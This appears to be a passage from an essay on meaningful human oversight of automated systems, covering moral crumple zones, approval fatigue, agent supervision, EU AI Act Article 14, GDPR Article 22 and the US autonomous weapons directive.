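In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The operators were heavily blamed, but a light in the control room had led them to believe that a valve was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

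By this argument, an approval step can leave the operator worse off. It records who agreed to the action, and consent fatigue makes it likely that the person agreed without really checking it. A company could ask for approval mainly to obtain that record.

A case from 2018 supports Elish, although the driver's role there was to override the system. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could have braked but was looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but she was the only one of the parties criticised by the investigators to face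 a criminal charge.

Blame does not always fall on the person closest to the event. The Nagoya commission spread it across the crew, the airline, the manufacturer and the French regulator. The patients in the Cigna case are suing the company, not the doctors who signed. After the Tornado was shot down, US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures, and nobody faced charges or discipline (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). That was fair to the crew, but it shows the risk that nobody is held responsible if the operator lacked real authority and the people who wrote the procedures and chose the settings do not answer for them either.

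Elish's argument is therefore best taken as a warning about a common outcome, not a rule. It applies only to approvals that fail the four conditions. The people who can make those conditions hold are usually the designer and the employer, who decide what the screen shows, how many cases a person handles, and whether the stop button works. It would be reasonable for them to carry the responsibility wherever a condition fails.

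Others doubt that the number of approvals has much to do with authority. When Anthropic published its early figures on how people supervise Claude Code, it argued that requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It said the important thing was whether people could monitor the agent and step in. Anthropic sells the agent and gains if users interrupt it less, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. An operator who has 40 minutes a day for supervision can give 200 requests 12 seconds each. If the operator instead makes eight decisions, such as how much money an agent may spend or whether it may publish anything, each can get five minutes, which is enough time to understand the decision, ask a question and change the terms.

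The weak point of this arrangement is who chooses the eight. If the operator picks them, or they follow a fixed list that the operator has agreed to, the arrangement probably gives the operator more authority than 200 hurried approvals. If the software picks them, the operator has authority only over what it flags as important, and no one reviews a dangerous action that it misclassifies. The Patriot crew had a full minute for one important decision, but the system had already misidentified the target.

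### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed general rule on human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or lenders use to assess credit. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
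- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Article 26 adds that organisations using such systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers overseers' knowledge and their power to refuse. It does not set a minimum time for a decision or protect people who refuse, although an organisation that punished refusals would struggle to claim that its overseers had authority. It also leaves open the choice between approval and veto, except for systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm such an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities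 if it would be disproportionate.

These duties do not yet bind high-risk systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law that took effect on 27 July. The new dates, reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

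Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent by the person affected, and decisions that national law authorises. For contracts and consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

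The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add an approval step, because a decision that a person really makes falls outside the article. European data protection authorities anticipated this, and their guidelines require the human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly fail that test, though European law does not govern Cigna's American plans. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since set a similar test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it.

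In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. A bank employee's final signature does not necessarily take the process outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A timed veto would be even harder to defend, since a decision that takes effect because nobody objected has probably involved no person.

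US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. A weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator supervises it and can stop it.

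The screens and controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. This rule is meant to prevent misunderstandings like that of the F/A-18 crew, who did not know that making the launchers ready would fire them.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks by missiles or other equipment are exempt, which seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode. Supervised weapons must let operators stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage, but the directive does not set a minimum time for them to do so. A 15-second window could comply if testing showed that crews could stop an engagement in that time.
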